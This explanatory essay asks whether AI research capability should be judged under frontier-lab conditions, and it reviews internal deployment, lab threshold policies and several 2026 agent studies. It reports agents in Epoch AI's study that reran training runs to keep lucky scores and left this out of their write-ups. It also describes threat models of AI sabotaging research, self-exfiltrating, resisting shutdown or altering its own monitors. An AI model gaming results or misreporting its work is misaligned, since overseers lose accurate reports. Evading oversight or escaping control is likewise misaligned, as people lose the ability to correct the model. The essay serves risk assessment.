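# Internal use at AI labs as the baseline for judging dangerous AI research capability

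## AI research inside a frontier lab and how its automation is tested

AI research is the work of improving AI systems by choosing ideas, writing code, running experiments, analysing results and training models. Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and they now use their own models for part of this work. Evaluators inside and outside the labs test how much of it a model can do, because they worry that a model able to do AI research could speed up AI progress beyond what people can oversee. The results depend heavily on the resources the model has, and a lab can supply far more than most tests do.

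Much of this use happens out of public view. A lab can let its own staff use a model before it sells access to anyone else, or without ever selling access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this internal deployment, which it defines as making an AI system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop of lab staff, academics and officials, found that labs often use new models for AI research before the public gets them.

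### One idea, six phases

Detailed accounts of what AI researchers do all day are scarce. O\*NET, the standard American database of occupations, covers about 1,000 jobs, but its nearest entry lists vague tasks such as analysing problems involving computer hardware and software. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI proposed a more detailed list in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which sorts more than sixty tasks into six categories. The list is based on a literature review and brainstorming, not on observation of researchers at work. OpenAI nonetheless adopted the categories within three months to classify how its researchers use AI. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the six phases as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

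In a hypothetical example, a lab shuffles its training texts at random, and a researcher suspects that training on the easy texts first and the hard ones last would produce a better language model.

A lab has more research ideas than chips to try them on, so somebody has to decide which ideas get people's time and compute (the computing power that the work consumes). Making that decision uses little compute, but it requires knowledge of what the lab has already tried (including unpublished failures), a sense of which gains matter for the next model, and the authority to assign people and chips. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what AI systems write there. Models do have some skill at comparing ideas, which is a much narrower task than running a research programme. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues,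 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases beating human experts.

In the design phase, the team turns the hunch into something it can test. It decides what counts as an easy text, how large a model must be to show the effect, and what to compare it with. Expertise and records of earlier experiments matter most here. Where this phase ends is a matter of convention. Chan and colleagues count writing code and collecting data as part of designing an experiment, while Epoch AI treats them as a separate phase.

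That is the build phase, and for this idea it already takes substantial resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the number of examples in a model's main training data at billions or trillions. Each would need a difficulty score, and the practical way to score them is with another model. Toner and colleagues describe labs using models as judges at massive scale, including to filter training data. The team also needs the training data and the lab's private code for feeding it into training.

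The run phase uses most of the chips. A first trial on a small model may take one machine and a single command. But a gain in a small model can disappear in a large one, so the team repeats the trial at larger sizes. Large runs are difficult because engineers have to spread them across many machines, watch for signs of failure and step in while the run is under way, often by rule of thumb. Epoch AI also includes maintaining large computing clusters and keeping models that already serve customers stable in this phase. The trials use experiment compute, which is the computing power a lab uses to test ideas rather than to carry out the final training run or serve customers. The final run is much larger than the trials. Pre-training, the stage that gives a model its broad base of knowledge, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International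 AI Safety Report 2026*.

If the model trained on sorted texts comes out slightly better, the researchers analyse the result by checking whether the gain is larger than the ordinary variation between runs and whether anything else changed by accident. For this they need logs, comparable past runs and good evaluations. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems already help by drawing charts and spotting patterns across runs.

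The researcher then has to write up the finding, answer objections and persuade the team in charge of the next core model to include it. This takes almost no compute but a lot of access to people. Some of this work may become unnecessary as automation advances, since AI systems could pass results to one another without writing memos. If the team agrees, the change goes into the core training run, and the outcome informs the next round of decisions. OpenAI points out that a failure at any one step can hold up the whole loop.

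Some phases have been automated more than others. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers, who judged engineering tasks easier to automate than generating ideas. By August 2026, AI use at OpenAI had grown in all six phases, and the research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour. People still made most of the decisions.

### What a test gives the model

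The AI systems that do this work are agents, which are models that developers have set up to act over many steps with tools rather than answer a question and stop. An agent can open a terminal, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. The software around the model is called scaffolding.

An agent's affordances are what it is given to work with: compute, time, tools, data, internet access, code and human help. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out that affordances partly determine how close a model gets to the limit of its abilities. For example, a model that is able to correspond by email can't send anything without access to an email system.

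Most evaluations of AI research ability are sandboxed tests, which put the agent in a closed environment with a set task, fixed resources and a scoring rule. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) explains that scores from such tests can be too high or too low. A task defined precisely enough to score can also be trained on, so a high score may reflect practice on similar tasks. A low score may mean only that the evaluator did not spend enough to bring out the model's best work.

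The same agent could be tested on the easy-texts-first idea in two trials. In the first, it has eight hours, one GPU (a graphics processing unit, the usual chip for training AI models), a small public dataset and a starter script. Its task is to reduce a small language model's error on texts outside the model's training data. The agent tries a few orderings, keeps the best and receives a score. Whoever wrote the test has already decided what to study and done most of the design, and the agent has no team to persuade at the end. The trial covers building, running and analysing an experiment, all on a small scale.

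In the second trial, the agent has a cluster of 1,000 GPUs for a week, the lab's code and a colleague it can ask for help. This gives it 168,000 GPU-hours, 21,000 times the eight it had in the first trial. The agent can check whether the gain holds in larger models, and it can reuse a difficulty scorer that another team built last year. When its runs keep crashing, the colleague recognises a known fault in the data-loading code, so the agent loses ten minutes instead of two days.

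The same model might produce a gain too small to tell from noise in the first trial and a method that the lab adopts in the second. The first trial may have missed a capability the model already had. Or part of the second trial's success may be due to the cluster and the colleague, in which case "the model can do AI research" is the wrong description. Either way, a bare statement that the model can or cannot do the task is incomplete. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim is really about a testing configuration if it leaves out how the evaluators drew out the performance. The paper cites a 2024 finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that on certain agent tasks such differences in method changed results much more than differences between model versions did.

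Evaluators who want to know the most a system could do test it in an upper-bound setting, with ample compute and time, good tools and often a person to clear obstacles. Human help is allowed because an agent may stall on a CAPTCHA, a policy refusal or a broken server, none of which has much to do with the ability being tested. A single success can show that something is possible, whereas measuring average performance requires many attempts. Despite its name, an upper-bound test strictly establishes only a lower bound on what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that failure in a test is weak evidence that a capability is absent, because the evaluators may not have found the way to bring it out.

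A test setting is realistic if its affordances match those of actual use. These depend on the user, since a student with a laptop, a software firm that pays for access and a frontier lab's own research staff would give the same model very different things to work with. Giving the model more help does not necessarily make a test more realistic. An upper-bound test may offer help that no real user would provide, while a test that accurately copies the student's setup would offer little.

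### Why automated AI research counts as dangerous

The first reason is speed. If AI systems do more of the research, better systems may arrive sooner and do still more of it. Fortune (2026) describes the goal that OpenAI and other companies pursue under the name of recursive self-improvement: models that design and build the next, more capable generation with little human intervention. In the most alarming version, the gains compound, and a productivity boost of perhaps 20 per cent grows to tenfold, then a hundredfold, in what researchers call an intelligence explosion. Society would have less time to notice new capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to prepare for them. There is serious doubt about whether the loop would run that way. Toner and colleagues set out several ways in which it might not: each round of research could yield too little to drive the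 next, people could keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, or the slowest remaining task could limit the overall speed. For example, if AI did nine tenths of the work instantly but did not speed up the other tenth, research would go only ten times faster. The workshop's participants disagreed widely about how likely an explosion is, but broadly agreed that it is possible and warrants preparation now.

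The other reason is that people may lose control of the process. Chan and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen this gap because agents produce more code and experiments than staff can review, and researchers who no longer do the work by hand lose the detailed knowledge that lets them catch mistakes. A system with goals its developers did not intend could then use its role in the research to shape its successors. Automation could also narrow the gap, since agents leave extensive logs, automated monitors can watch them continuously, and researchers freed from routine coding could spend the time on checking. If they used that time to go faster instead, the need for checks would rise again. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recounts a 2024 call by an international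 group of scientists for a red line against any AI system improving itself without explicit human approval and assistance, and adds that nobody has settled what meaningful approval would involve. OpenAI, which is trying to build an automated researcher, writes that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

People who agree that dangerous AI research capability is worth monitoring disagree about how to measure it. Supporters of the lab baseline argue that conditions inside a frontier lab are the realistic setting for judging this capability, so a closed test that leaves them out may understate the danger. Supporters of fixed tests would give every system the same task, resources and scoring rule, because otherwise nobody can compare models or repeat the result. Others would measure the pace of research itself, because they think the speedup in AI progress is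 what ultimately matters.

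## The case for judging capability under lab conditions

Supporters of the lab baseline begin with where the strongest models are and what their owners want from them. The argument runs as follows:

1. The most advanced AI systems exist inside the labs that develop them, and people there put them to work before anyone outside can.
2. Automating AI research is the most valuable use a lab has for such a system.
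3. The lab holds the resources that research needs, such as compute, private code and training data, and it gains by letting the system use them.
4. A test without those resources can therefore miss a danger that is already present.

Most of the material for the first three steps comes from Stix and colleagues, in a report published in April 2025 by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems. They used this material to argue that companies and governments need rules for internal deployment. The fourth step applies the same reasoning to how evaluators equip a test.

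### Stronger models inside than outside

Public evidence for the first step is thin, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, a speech generator, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, about six months before ChatGPT's release. Companies or their staff chose to disclose these cases, so they don't show how long the lag typically is. The reasons for a delay also matter. OpenAI used the early Voice Engine for safety research, which is different from holding a model back to get ahead of rivals.

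Claude Mythos Preview is a more recent and better documented case. Anthropic let its staff use an early version from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, 42 days later. Before opening it to widespread internal use, the company spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) to make sure it would not damage internal infrastructure. This was its first such review. Even in April, Anthropic gave the model only to a small number of partners, for defending computer systems, so the general public had to wait longer than six weeks. The company limited access because Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

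The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* says that Anthropic came to use the model broadly in the meantime, "often with greater affordances and less frequent human-interaction" than earlier models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to some outside groups for testing, including government organisations, but any other evaluator who tested Anthropic's models in March was working with a weaker generation. The lag for the finished model was somewhat shorter than 42 days, because staff received only an early version in February.

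### Harm before release

In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. This is the main reason a lag matters. The safety policies of the time, including those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, concentrated on testing a model before its public release. METR compared this to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which make sense when the main risk falls on the person who uses the product.

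METR described several ways this could happen. Someone could steal the model or the secrets behind it and use them to cause harm. Employees could misuse the model for their own ends. An AI agent with goals its developers did not intend could sabotage research, copy itself out of the company's computers or persuade people to help it. Theft is a risk from the moment training ends and remains one for as long as the company holds the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), even if the company stops using the model internally. METR drew a parallel with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which governments require strong security long before anyone deploys them.

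METR considered pre-release tests necessary but insufficient. It asked labs to test earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use, and to forecast what their next models could do. It also asked for internal monitoring, better security and more openness about unreleased models.

Most of this concerns the timing of tests. A lab could meet the request for earlier testing by running the same sandboxed test two months sooner, still with eight hours and a single GPU. That test would fall short of the lab baseline because it would give the model far fewer resources than the lab's own researchers give it.

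### Why a lab would put its best model on research

Stix and colleagues call AI researchers a frontier lab's scarcest and most valuable labour. A lab that automated their work might go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. They suggest that the income from selling access to a model could look small by comparison. They also expect the first company to reach AI that matches people across most tasks to gain an advantage that competitors could not overcome. That company would have a reason to keep its best systems to itself, since selling them would help rivals catch up.

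This was a forecast about "a given future point". The part about labs using their models for research has since come true. In September 2026, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reported Anthropic's figure that Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's model research and development. By "leading", Anthropic meant that Claude could complete most of a task from start to finish after a high-level instruction, with people supervising. By then, agents at OpenAI were doing more workdays of research effort than the human staff.

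Whether research is the *most* valuable use is harder to establish, because no lab publishes what an hour of its model's time is worth in research and in sales. But the argument depends only on labs making serious use of strong models for research, which they do.

### What internal deployment changes

Stix and colleagues describe three features that set an internally deployed system apart, the first of which is weaker safeguards. Before release, developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, and they may limit its ability to run code, browse the internet or remember earlier sessions. A lab can use the model internally before adding any of these safeguards. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request. Since safeguards tend to reduce what a model can do, staff have a reason to want fewer of them. An evaluator who tests the public version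 may therefore mistake a refusal or a blocked tool for a lack of ability. A lab can avoid this mistake by testing a helpful-only version, as Anthropic did in some of its risk evaluations of Mythos Preview. Outside evaluators can do the same only if the lab gives them such a version.

The second feature, privileged access, concerns who can use the system. It might be open to the whole company, a few teams or only the leadership. These users may also be able to write the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every request. Other AI systems can be users too, with or without a person watching.

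Privileged application refers to what those users do with the system. In its lightest use, the system answers questions and speeds up someone's existing work. It can also take over part of a project and hand the results back. In its most extensive use, it acts as a virtual worker that makes its own decisions on a whole project, or on work that used to occupy entire teams. A sandboxed test can imitate a virtual worker doing one self-contained task much more easily than it can imitate the work of a department.

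The resources come with permissions, which Stix and colleagues sort into access, write and execute. An agent testing whether easy texts should come first in training could use access permission to read the lab's training code and the logs of past runs. Write permission would let it add its own code for sorting the texts. Execute permission would let it start runs on the cluster and merge the result into the code that trains the next model. Stix and colleagues think it plausible that future systems will hold many such permissions at once, because the work would be hard to do without them.

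They also acknowledge that, when they wrote, no public evidence showed what labs gave their systems. Later disclosures, such as Anthropic's remark about greater affordances for Mythos Preview, are consistent with what they expected but don't list what the systems were given. A lab also has reasons to limit its systems, since Stix and colleagues note that every extra permission widens the risks and makes a system harder to oversee. A cautious lab might block access to its most sensitive code or require a person to approve each large run. Evaluators who want to copy lab conditions therefore need to know which permissions and restrictions a lab applies.

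### How developers define the danger

Developers' own safety policies provide some of the best support for the lab baseline. These policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company promises stronger precautions. Anthropic and OpenAI both define their thresholds for automated AI research by what happens inside their own companies.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July 2026 gives two ways to reach its threshold for AI research capability. The first is that Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" within a factor of five of the competitive cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" in the pace of AI progress, for reasons that probably relate to automated AI research. Anthropic would have to observe or expect overall AI capabilities progressing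 at twice both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three model generations, without significant AI contributions to research. Automation, rather than more staff or compute, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years' worth of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers in a baseline year use three times as much compute and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Gains multiply from year to year, so doubling the rate would mean a gain of about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a single year, not 18-fold.

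The definition concerns acceleration, the factor by which AI progress as a whole is faster than in an earlier reference period. This differs from researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's effective output. If every researcher became twice as productive but the number of chips stayed the same, progress might speed up by much less than a factor of two. An earlier version of the policy could be read either way, and Anthropic (2026) reworded it in April to make clear that it meant acceleration.

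OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses both researcher uplift and the pace of AI progress to set its thresholds for AI self-improvement. OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. A model reaches the "High" threshold when its impact equals "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. The "Critical" threshold requires either a superhuman research-scientist agent or AI that produces an improvement the size of a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The faster pace would have to last for several months. OpenAI's example of that pace is four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

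OpenAI's precautions at the High threshold also support judging capability under lab conditions. For biological weapons, the company requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model to customers, but for self-improvement it requires stronger security and sets no condition on release. That makes sense if the danger comes from what the company or a thief might do with the model, rather than from what customers do.

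In November 2026 OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI describing it as the first such model it was "deploying externally", which leaves open whether an unreleased model reached that level earlier. The release also shows that OpenAI was willing to sell a model that speeds up the company's own research, so the forecast that labs would keep such systems to themselves has not held in every case.

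Under these definitions, a small public test cannot settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the thresholds depend on a particular company's staff, compute and past progress. The same model might cross OpenAI's threshold at OpenAI but have much less effect at a company with a tenth of the chips. But the definitions do not require testing under lab conditions. In April, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not reached the company's threshold, part of which requires measuring the pace of progress and finding its cause. A test that does not resemble a lab could still contribute to that judgement.

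### Which dangers call for lab conditions

The lab is the obvious setting for judging whether a developer could speed up its own research, because that is where the developer would use the model. Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons similarly depend on who might use the model and what resources they would have. For known weapons, the company asks whether a model would significantly help individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For novel weapons, it imagines a programme with millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from leading universities, because it wants to consider teams that might realistically try to develop them.

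| Source of the danger | What the model would have to work with |
|---|---|
| A developer speeds up its own research | The lab's compute, code, data, tools and staff |
| A thief copies the weights | The thief's own chips and staff, plus any research methods stolen along with the weights |
| An intruder runs hidden jobs in the lab | As much of the lab's compute as the intruder can take unnoticed |
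| Someone downloads an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published | Anything from a laptop to a large company's cluster, usually without the developer's private code |
| A copy runs outside the lab without permission | Only the compute, money and help it can obtain for itself |

Thieves' resources vary the most. A small criminal group with stolen weights might have a few rented machines and nobody who has trained a large model. A state with its own AI programme could offer something close to lab conditions, especially if it also stole the developer's research methods. Open-weight models raise a similar difficulty, because a rival lab can download them as easily as a student can.

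A copy running without permission would first have to find its own resources. A model might be excellent at research when a lab supplies everything but very bad at renting a server under a false name. OpenAI treats finding resources as part of a separate capability, autonomous replication and adaptation, which also includes surviving, making copies and resisting shutdown. Until 2025 OpenAI grouped this capability with self-improvement under "model autonomy". It then split them, partly because it uses different evaluations for each.

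Where the copy runs matters as much as its lack of permission. Stix and colleagues warn that an internally deployed system might be able to read and change its own weights, the code that trains its successors or the tools that monitor it. A system that misused this access would have many of the lab's resources while it stayed on the lab's machines, so lab conditions would again be the right setting for a test until it left.

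So neither kind of result carries over to the other setting. The agent might find a better way to order training texts when it has 1,000 GPUs and a helpful colleague, but a stolen copy on rented machines might not. And an agent that finds nothing with one GPU might still succeed in the lab. Supporters of the lab baseline have a reason to put the developer's case first. Anthropic points out that faster AI research could make all the other threats on its list arrive quickly too, including those involving thieves and small groups.

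### Understated or unknown

The fourth step of the argument can support either the strong conclusion that sandboxed tests understate the danger or the weaker one that they leave its size unknown. People who find the first three steps convincing can easily move from the weaker conclusion to the stronger one, which needs more evidence.

Let *s*(*a*, *t*) be the rate at which a model succeeds at task *t* when it has affordances *a*. A sandboxed test measures *s*(*a*_test, *t*_test), but the danger depends on *s*(*a*_lab, *t*_lab). If the task were the same in both places and extra resources never lowered the success rate, then *s*(*a*_lab, *t*) would be at least as high as *s*(*a*_test, *t*). The test would then never overstate the model's success, and the strong reading would follow.

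But the task also changes, from lowering one error figure on a small model in the sandbox to finding a method in the lab that still works in a large model and that another team is willing to adopt. Suppose an agent succeeds at the sandbox task 60 per cent of the time with one GPU and would succeed 90 per cent of the time with a cluster. At the lab's harder task, it might succeed only 20 per cent of the time, even with the cluster. The score of 60 per cent would then understate what the agent can do on the sandbox task with good equipment and overstate how well it would do at the lab's task.

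The evidence from Mythos Preview is mixed in this way. Late in its evaluations, Anthropic discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model, which shows that a lab's own tests can err on the low side. But staff also overestimated the model when they used it under realistic conditions. In the first weeks of internal use, they credited it with several large research contributions of its own, and *Excerpts and Notes on Mythos Model Card* reproduces Anthropic's finding that these early claims did not hold up.

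The weak reading has firmer support. Mythos Preview scored at or near the maximum on many of Anthropic's most concrete and objective tests, so those tests couldn't show how much further its abilities went. Anthropic had to rely instead on trends in performance, which it called highly noisy, and on reports from its own staff, which it called subjective and not necessarily reliable. Moving the assessment into the lab gave the company more relevant evidence but not a precise answer.

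The weak reading is also easy to abuse. Every test lacks something that a frontier lab has, so a critic could dismiss any low score by pointing to whatever was missing. To avoid this, a supporter of the lab baseline has to name the missing resource and explain why it would change the result. The best check would be to give the same model the same task twice, once with the test's resources and once with the lab's. If the second score were much higher, the strong reading would hold for that model and task. Only a lab, or an evaluator working inside one, can run the second trial.

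## The case for fixed tests under equal conditions

Supporters of fixed tests object to a standard that only a lab can apply. They would give human experts and AI systems the same test, with the same chips and the same amount of time. They accept that this looks little like work in a frontier lab, but it produces results that outsiders can compare.

Suppose one lab reports that its agent, using 1,000 GPUs, found a better way to order training texts, and another reports that its agent, using 100, found nothing. The second agent may be worse at research, or it may have had too few chips or less helpful colleagues. If both agents take the same test with one GPU and eight hours, chips and colleagues can't explain a difference in their results. Fixed conditions also help when comparing successive models from one lab. Labs keep adding compute and improving their tools, so a newer model may do better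 in the lab mainly because of those changes.

Agents' scores are easier to interpret when human experts take the same test. An agent's score of 0.6 means little without knowing that a good researcher scores 0.9 with the same equipment in the same time.

A test that gives humans and AI models equal amounts of one resource can leave them very unequal in another. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave human experts and AI models the same computing budget on a set of research problems. An attempt by the best model cost $282 on average, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123, mostly in salary. If total spending had been equal instead, the model would have had about thirty times as much money to spend. Evaluators therefore have to say which resource they held equal, because a model that does worse than experts given the same hours might do better than them given the same money.

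### From a failed test to a conclusion

RE-Bench (Wijk and colleagues, 2024), an early example of this kind of comparison, consists of seven problems in research engineering, the practical side of AI research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of automatically scored environments for comparing agents and human experts under time limits. It also uses fairly powerful hardware. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) lists it as needing 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, the amount on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, for 8 to 32 hours. An eight-hour attempt that kept all eight chips busy would use 64 GPU-hours.

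A test like this supports an inference from failure, which runs as follows:

1. An expert and an agent attempt the same task with the same chips and hours, under the same scoring rule.
2. The expert makes clear progress, so the task is possible with those resources.
3. The agent does much worse, although the evaluators made a serious effort to set it up well.
4. The agent therefore lacks some skill that the expert used.
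5. The expert's job also requires that skill, usually on longer and less tidy problems, so the agent cannot yet replace the expert.

The second step answers the most obvious objection to closed tests, that they leave out what a lab supplies. The expert also worked without the lab's private code and colleagues, and still managed the tasks. If the expert scores 80 and the agent 40, and the lab's resources would add 15 points to each, the agent would still be far behind. The inference therefore holds even if the test doesn't resemble a lab, as long as moving into one would not help the agent much more than it would help the expert.

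The comparison also makes an agent's failure more informative. When an agent fails at a task that nobody else has tried, the task may be impossible in the time allowed. An expert's success rules out that explanation, but the agent may still have failed because of a poor set-up, so the third step remains the hardest to establish.

Supporters of fixed tests can treat a clear failure as reassuring without treating a pass as proof of danger. An agent that matches an expert for a day on a problem someone else has defined may still do very badly on a six-month project that changes direction along the way.

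A failed test is reassuring only about whether AI can replace researchers. An agent that writes code quickly but chooses bad experiments can't take over a researcher's job, but it may save that researcher hours every day. A failed test is therefore relevant to the part of Anthropic's threshold that concerns substituting for all its research staff, but much less relevant to OpenAI's High threshold, which a model can reach by being a very good assistant. Trials of people working with AI, such as METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), examine that kind of help.

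A failure also applies only to the models that failed, and it can be out of date within two years. RE-Bench's 2024 results concern agents several generations older than those in use today. In Jaffe and Sherburn's later measurements, experts needed only about 7 per cent of the compute that OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, used to reach the same result. The best model of autumn 2026 was more efficient than the experts.

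### Four tests from 2026

More recent evidence comes from four studies, including those by Jaffe and Sherburn and by Kirgis and colleagues. In the third, Garikaparthi and colleagues built ResearchGym, a benchmark based on published research papers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the fourth, an October 2026 test by Epoch AI of whether models could invent a training method.

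| Study | The agent's task | What the agent had | The human standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garikaparthi and colleagues | Improve on existing methods for five problems from 2025 conference papers | One GPU, 12 hours and $10 of model use per run | Existing methods, and the papers' own solutions |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Answer the main question of an unpublished paper and write up the result | Six days, $3,000 of model use, GPU credits and the open web | Review by the paper's original authors |
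| Owen and Bye | Invent a method for the later stages of training a model | 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet | The gain from a recent human method |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Choose experiments and interpret the results on eight research problems | One H100 for 40 hours, with another agent to write the code | The best expert attempt on each problem |

Only Jaffe and Sherburn had human experts take the same test. The other studies held the agents' conditions fixed but compared the results with finished human work, which had usually taken much longer. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the original authors used far more time and GPU-hours on their papers than the agents did. They reduced the mismatch by taking only one question from each paper and basing the computing budget on what the authors thought that question needed, but nobody showed that a person could have answered it in six days.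 The second step of the inference is therefore missing or incomplete in three of the four studies, and the agents' failures in those studies are weaker evidence than a loss to an expert with the same equipment.

### When the agents failed

Garikaparthi and colleagues built each problem in ResearchGym from a research paper. They kept the paper's data, scoring code and older methods but removed its new method, and the agent had to find a method of its own that beat the older ones. Garikaparthi and colleagues ran an agent built on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, three times on each of the five problems. It beat the strongest older method in 1 of 15 runs. On average it completed about a quarter of the 39 smaller tasks that made up the problems.

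The agent's one success was on a problem about explaining the predictions of time-series models, where it outdid the method published in the paper. So the agent could occasionally do very good work, but not reliably.

Garikaparthi and colleagues then tried to find out what was limiting the agent. They resumed the best run on each problem with another 12 hours and $10, but the results did not improve. They also gave the agent the central idea of the missing method. On a problem about teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones, the agent reached about 79 per cent accuracy with the hint, compared with 80 per cent in its best run without it and 87 per cent for the strongest older method. On another problem, the agent understood the hint and planned a sensible program to generate extra training data, but the program never produced any. The agent scored 71, against more than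 4,000 for the published method.

Lab conditions might well have changed some of these results, but not by supplying more chips, because the agent did worse when it could run several experiments at once. In one case it started three jobs, took their empty logs to mean they had failed, and cancelled them all after 52 minutes. A colleague or a good monitoring tool could have prevented that mistake, and a colleague could also have noticed that the data generator was producing nothing.

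A lab could also make many more attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1-in-15 chance of success, ten attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success, and 45 would give about a 95 per cent chance. The lab could then use an automatic score to find the successful attempt easily. But the success came on one problem, and the agent failed in all 12 runs on the other four. The average rate may therefore be too low for that problem and much too high for the rest.

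By the middle of 2026, better models had overcome much of the engineering difficulty. Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model differs from the data it was built for. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faulty GPU environments. Before the trial, nine of the eleven collaborators who responded on this point had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The only such error was a bug in the scaffolding, which the researchers fixed.

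The original authors nonetheless rejected both papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked data, dropped the ambitious ones within about ten hours, and then wrote up negative results. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

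Both agents ended with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, even after a 24-hour extension, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before a deadline although its own AI reviewer had just rejected it. In a third run, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different scaffolding, the agent used up its whole budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It had spent most of the money trying out hypotheses and had little left for larger experiments or for writing.

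Kirgis and colleagues doubt that extra resources would have changed the outcome, because the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of experiments and data. That is reasonable for the first two runs, where more money would have done little unless something had also made the agents use it. It is less certain for the third, where more money might have helped, since the experiments were too small partly because the budget had run out.

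The runs are weaker evidence of what a good colleague would have added. The agents received criticism from AI reviewers, and much of it matched what the human experts later wrote. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, partly because the AI reviews listed fatal flaws beside trivial ones. A senior researcher might have saved the project by saying on the first afternoon that the data was useless and that nothing else mattered until the agent replaced it, but the result would then have depended partly on that researcher's judgement.

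Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and two papers are a very small sample. Some members of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team published the reviews and invited other experts to judge the material, but could release the agent's paper and detailed logs for only one of the two questions.

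Epoch AI's study gave the agents much more compute and a clearer target. Each agent had to develop a new method for post-training, the training that follows pre-training and shapes how a model behaves. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper that introduced it.

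On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. But its method made training much slower, and after Epoch AI adjusted for that, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the ones that happened to score well. Records of their work show they recognised that this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them at all. A lab that accepted such reports without checking would have wasted compute on methods that don't work.

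A lack of chips is unlikely to explain these results. The budget of 3,000 GPU-hours equals about 18 GPUs running for a week, which is small for a frontier lab but far more than most tests provide, and the agents used part of it to look for lucky runs. A lack of information doesn't fully explain the results either. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the original paper in training, and Epoch AI separately gave Fable 5 the paper's text, but none of the three matched the paper's result.

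Fable 5 does give one good reason to think a lab might see more than an outside tester. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities on frontier AI research. If the lab's own staff had a version without that limit, they could have gotten a better result from what was otherwise the same model. This does not explain GPT-5.6 Sol's weak result. Epoch AI also used only one human method as its standard, and a model might fail to rediscover that method but still find a different one.

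### When an agent beat the experts

The one study that gave people and AI equal computing budgets produced the opposite result. Jaffe and Sherburn set out to measure research taste, the ability to choose good problems and experiments and draw the right conclusions from the results. They supplied the problems, so they tested only how well people and AI chose and interpreted experiments.

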